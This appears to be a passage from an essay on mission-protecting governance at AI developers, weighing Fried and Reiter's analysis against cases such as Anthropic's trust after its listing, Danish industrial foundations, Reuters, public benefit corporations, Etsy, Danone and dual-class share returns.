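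Fried and Reiter also judge the board mainly by one decision. If the board did save the Waterbury factory, it did its job by achieving part of its mission at some cost to Unilever. Successes like this attract little attention, so the board may have had more of them during its twenty quiet years.

The Ben & Jerry's directors also had less power than Fried and Reiter's label "fully insulated" suggests. Unilever defeated the boycott because it controlled the assets and could hand them to Zinger. Magnum later removed directors by rewriting the bylaws, although the directors have challenged this in court. An auditor should therefore check who can change the rules on guardians' terms of office, and who controls the staff, money and contracts they need to carry out their decisions.

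Fried and Reiter acknowledge that a kill switch also makes guardians more likely to do too little, because they fear removal. They expect investors not to use the switch when humanity is really at risk, which is plausible if everyone agrees about the danger. But a board is more likely to face a model that is certain to make money and has perhaps a 2% chance of causing a disaster. Investors could then sincerely believe that the guardians were overreacting.

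### Anthropic's kill switch after the listing

When Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, Anthropic's investors could reportedly overrule its Long-Term Benefit Trust by a large majority. Zinner (2026) writes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the founders held a majority of the general votes when the company listed in November. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can now overrule the trust together. If so, outside investors have no part in the decision.

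The two scholars had expected a listing to dilute the founders' holdings and make it harder for them to block the other shareholders. Instead, the founders received a share that Anthropic can't dilute. Investors also seem to have lost a protection on the board. Under an earlier certificate, certain decisions could require approval from either 61% of the directors or a director chosen by investors. The trust's four directors out of seven make up 57%, which is below that threshold. By October 2026 that rule was no longer in the certificate, according to loops, though a private agreement with investors may have kept something like it.

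The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* that Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' control before the listing. They presumably agreed, since the company listed with that structure. This weakens Fried and Reiter's prediction that other companies with guardians will copy Anthropic's kill switch to reassure investors, because investors bought into Anthropic without a switch they could use themselves. The trustees still have reason to fear removal, but by the founders and employees rather than by investors.

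### Foundations that control listed companies

Fried and Reiter say that before OpenAI and Anthropic, only Ben & Jerry's had guardians of this kind. Their narrow definition requires outside investors, guardians who choose their own successors, and a mission that conflicts sharply with profit. The German engineering company Bosch and the clothing company Patagonia don't count because they have no outside investors.

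The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk has outside investors, but a foundation appoints most of its board. The foundation exists to give the company a stable basis and to support medical research, hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes. It needs dividends for nearly all of this, so it usually wants what other shareholders want. Another foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg. In the United States, a trust that supports a school holds about 80% of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey. Fried and Reiter conclude that these companies should not reassure OpenAI's investors, and they are right as far as conflict between a controlling nonprofit and other investors is concerned.

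The news agency Reuters is a closer precedent. When it listed in 1984, it gave trustees a special share with enough votes to block a takeover that threatened the independence of its news. Its successor, Thomson Reuters, still has such a share. In 2008 the trustees accepted a merger that gave the Thomson family control, despite a rule against any owner holding more than 15%. Reuters shows that trustees with a narrow task can coexist with investors for decades, and that they may make an exception when a large deal depends on it. Fried and Reiter could answer that unbiased news is good for a news agency's business.

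Research on the Danish foundations is mostly favourable. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish companies owned by foundations survived longer, replaced their managers less often and relied less on debt than other Danish companies. Foundations also kept their shares longer than other owners. Earlier studies had found the companies about as profitable as others, which is evidence against the view that people without a personal stake are bound to manage badly. But founders may be more likely to give a foundation a company that is already healthy, and long survival doesn't show that a company has taken care to avoid harming the public.

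Hansmann and Thomsen's *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021) compared more than a hundred foundation-owned Danish companies, using data from 2003 to 2008. Companies did better financially when the foundation kept its distance from management, for instance by having fewer people serve on both boards. This evidence is about profit rather than safety, but the likely reason is that people judge a business more objectively when they don't also run it. That reasoning also applies to OpenAI, where most of the nonprofit's directors sit on the company's board.

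A foundation that usually stays out of a company's management can still act quickly. In October 2025 Novo Nordisk's chair and its other independent directors agreed to leave after a disagreement with the foundation about how fast to renew the board. The episode shows that the foundation had power over the board, but it was responding to commercial trouble, so it remains unclear whether it would use that power to protect people outside the company.

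A public authority also supervises the Danish foundations and can remove board members who neglect their duties. Fried and Reiter concentrate on whether investors can remove the guardians, but a public supervisor can also hold them to account. OpenAI's nonprofit has two such supervisors, the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Anthropic's trust is not a charity and has no obvious public supervisor.

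Public supervisors have their own interests, however, so an auditor can't assume they will always put the mission first. In 2002 the Hershey trustees announced that they might sell the company, and its shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to protect the local community, and the trustees gave up the sale. Klick and Sitkoff (2008) estimated in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. California's attorney general likewise obtained OpenAI's promise to stay in the state, along with the commitments on safety.

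### Do public benefit corporations behave differently?

Most companies that want to protect a mission choose something simpler than a foundation, such as the public benefit corporation (PBC). Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, found that conventional venture capital firms do invest in PBCs, mostly at an early stage. A developer can therefore adopt this legal form and still raise outside money. Investors may accept it because they give up so little control.

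*The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (Fisch and Solomon, 2021) examines the purpose clauses of the most economically important PBCs and finds most of them too vague to have legal force or reliably constrain conduct. Lawsuits over these purposes are also rare, so courts put little pressure on a board that neglects its stated benefit.

The financial results of listed PBCs vary too widely to show much about the legal form. Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, became a PBC in 2021 with nearly unanimous support from its shareholders and kept growing. The shoe company Allbirds listed as a PBC the same year and lost more than 90% of its value within three years. Demand for the two companies' products explains more of this difference than their PBC status does.

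It is even harder to establish whether PBCs treat the public better. Founders who choose this form probably cared about social goals beforehand, so a simple comparison with other companies would mix the effect of the law with the effect of their intentions. A researcher could learn more by comparing changes in accidents, pay or pollution at companies that converted to PBCs with changes over the same period at similar companies that didn't. There are too few AI developers to do this well for them.

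### Etsy and Danone

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, shows what can happen when a commitment is easy to drop. It was a certified B Corp, meaning a nonprofit called B Lab had approved its social and environmental standards, but it went public in 2015 as an ordinary company. In 2017, when the share price was low, a hedge fund with a small stake demanded changes. The board replaced the chief executive, and the company cut more than a fifth of its staff. Etsy would have had to become a PBC to keep its certification, and its new management let the certification lapse instead.

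By 2021 Etsy's share price had risen more than tenfold. Investors could reasonably take the rise as proof that the old management had been wasteful, and a larger marketplace also helped many sellers. But the share price doesn't show whether Etsy became a better or worse employer, or what happened to sellers who disliked its new policies.

PBC status alone might not have changed the outcome, because shareholders could still have voted the directors out. The French food company Danone had a stronger legal commitment. In June 2020, more than 99% of its shareholders' votes supported writing a social mission into its articles. Nine months later, after pressure from activist investors over weak results, the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chief executive who had championed the change, although the mission stayed in the articles.

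Anthropic's and Meta's share structures would have blocked an activist investor campaign like the one at Etsy, whether or not their boards still cared about the mission.

### Founder control and stock returns

Defenders of founder control often cite stock returns. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) compares companies that have one class of shares with companies that have more than one, among those that listed in the United States between 1980 and 2024. In 2025, 41% of newly listed companies had more than one class, compared with about 10% since 1980. The table shows average returns over the three years after listing, or over a shorter period for the most recent companies.

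| Type of company | Number | Average return | Compared with the market | Compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, more than one class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
| Technology, one class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
| Other, more than one class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Other, one class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |

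The advantage over similar companies is large only in technology, and timing may explain part of it. Nearly half of the technology companies with more than one class of shares listed in 2015 or later, compared with about 7% of those with one class. Ritter adjusts for the market and for companies of similar size and valuation, but the two groups still mostly listed in different periods. A few very successful companies can also raise an average. The data cover all companies with more than one class of shares, not only those controlled by a founder.

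*The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reviews the wider research and finds it inconclusive on whether dual-class shares, which carry unequal votes, raise or lower a company's value. Its own data on 3,290 listings since 2000 show no sign that chief executives of dual-class companies stay in office longer. This counts against the simplest criticism, that founders use these shares to keep their jobs whatever happens. It doesn't settle the matter for Meta or SpaceX, whose founders are still in charge and can't be outvoted.

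Even a well-designed study of shareholder returns would not measure the effects on the people a safety decision is meant to protect. Cigarette companies earned high returns for their shareholders for much of the twentieth century. An AI developer's shares could likewise rise after it released a dangerous model if the harm fell on others.

### How far the comparisons reach

The sums of money are much larger at AI developers. Ben & Jerry's was giving its charitable foundation about $5 million a year by 2025, and the two were still fighting over that money in July 2026 (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). Delaying an AI model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars a month. AI developers also depend on outside capital and on researchers who can leave within days, whereas a mature brewer or drug maker can pay for most of its plans from profits.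 The people protecting OpenAI's and Anthropic's missions therefore have to resist more pressure than most of the people in these cases did.

Mistakes at an AI developer may also affect different people than mistakes at Ben & Jerry's. When the Ben & Jerry's board went too far, most of the cost fell on Unilever's investors, who had agreed to the arrangement, and on the licensee. If an AI developer's guardians do too little, the victims may be people who never dealt with the company. That is a reason to be more willing to tolerate excessive caution at an AI developer. Fried and Reiter fairly reply that less careful competitors may take over the projects a cautious company abandons, so outsiders don't always gain from its restraint.

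Novo Nordisk's risks are the most like an AI company's, since a bad drug can kill the people who take it. But its foundation has never had to be the last check on safety, because regulators must approve each drug before the company can sell it. No US law requires similar approval for an AI model.
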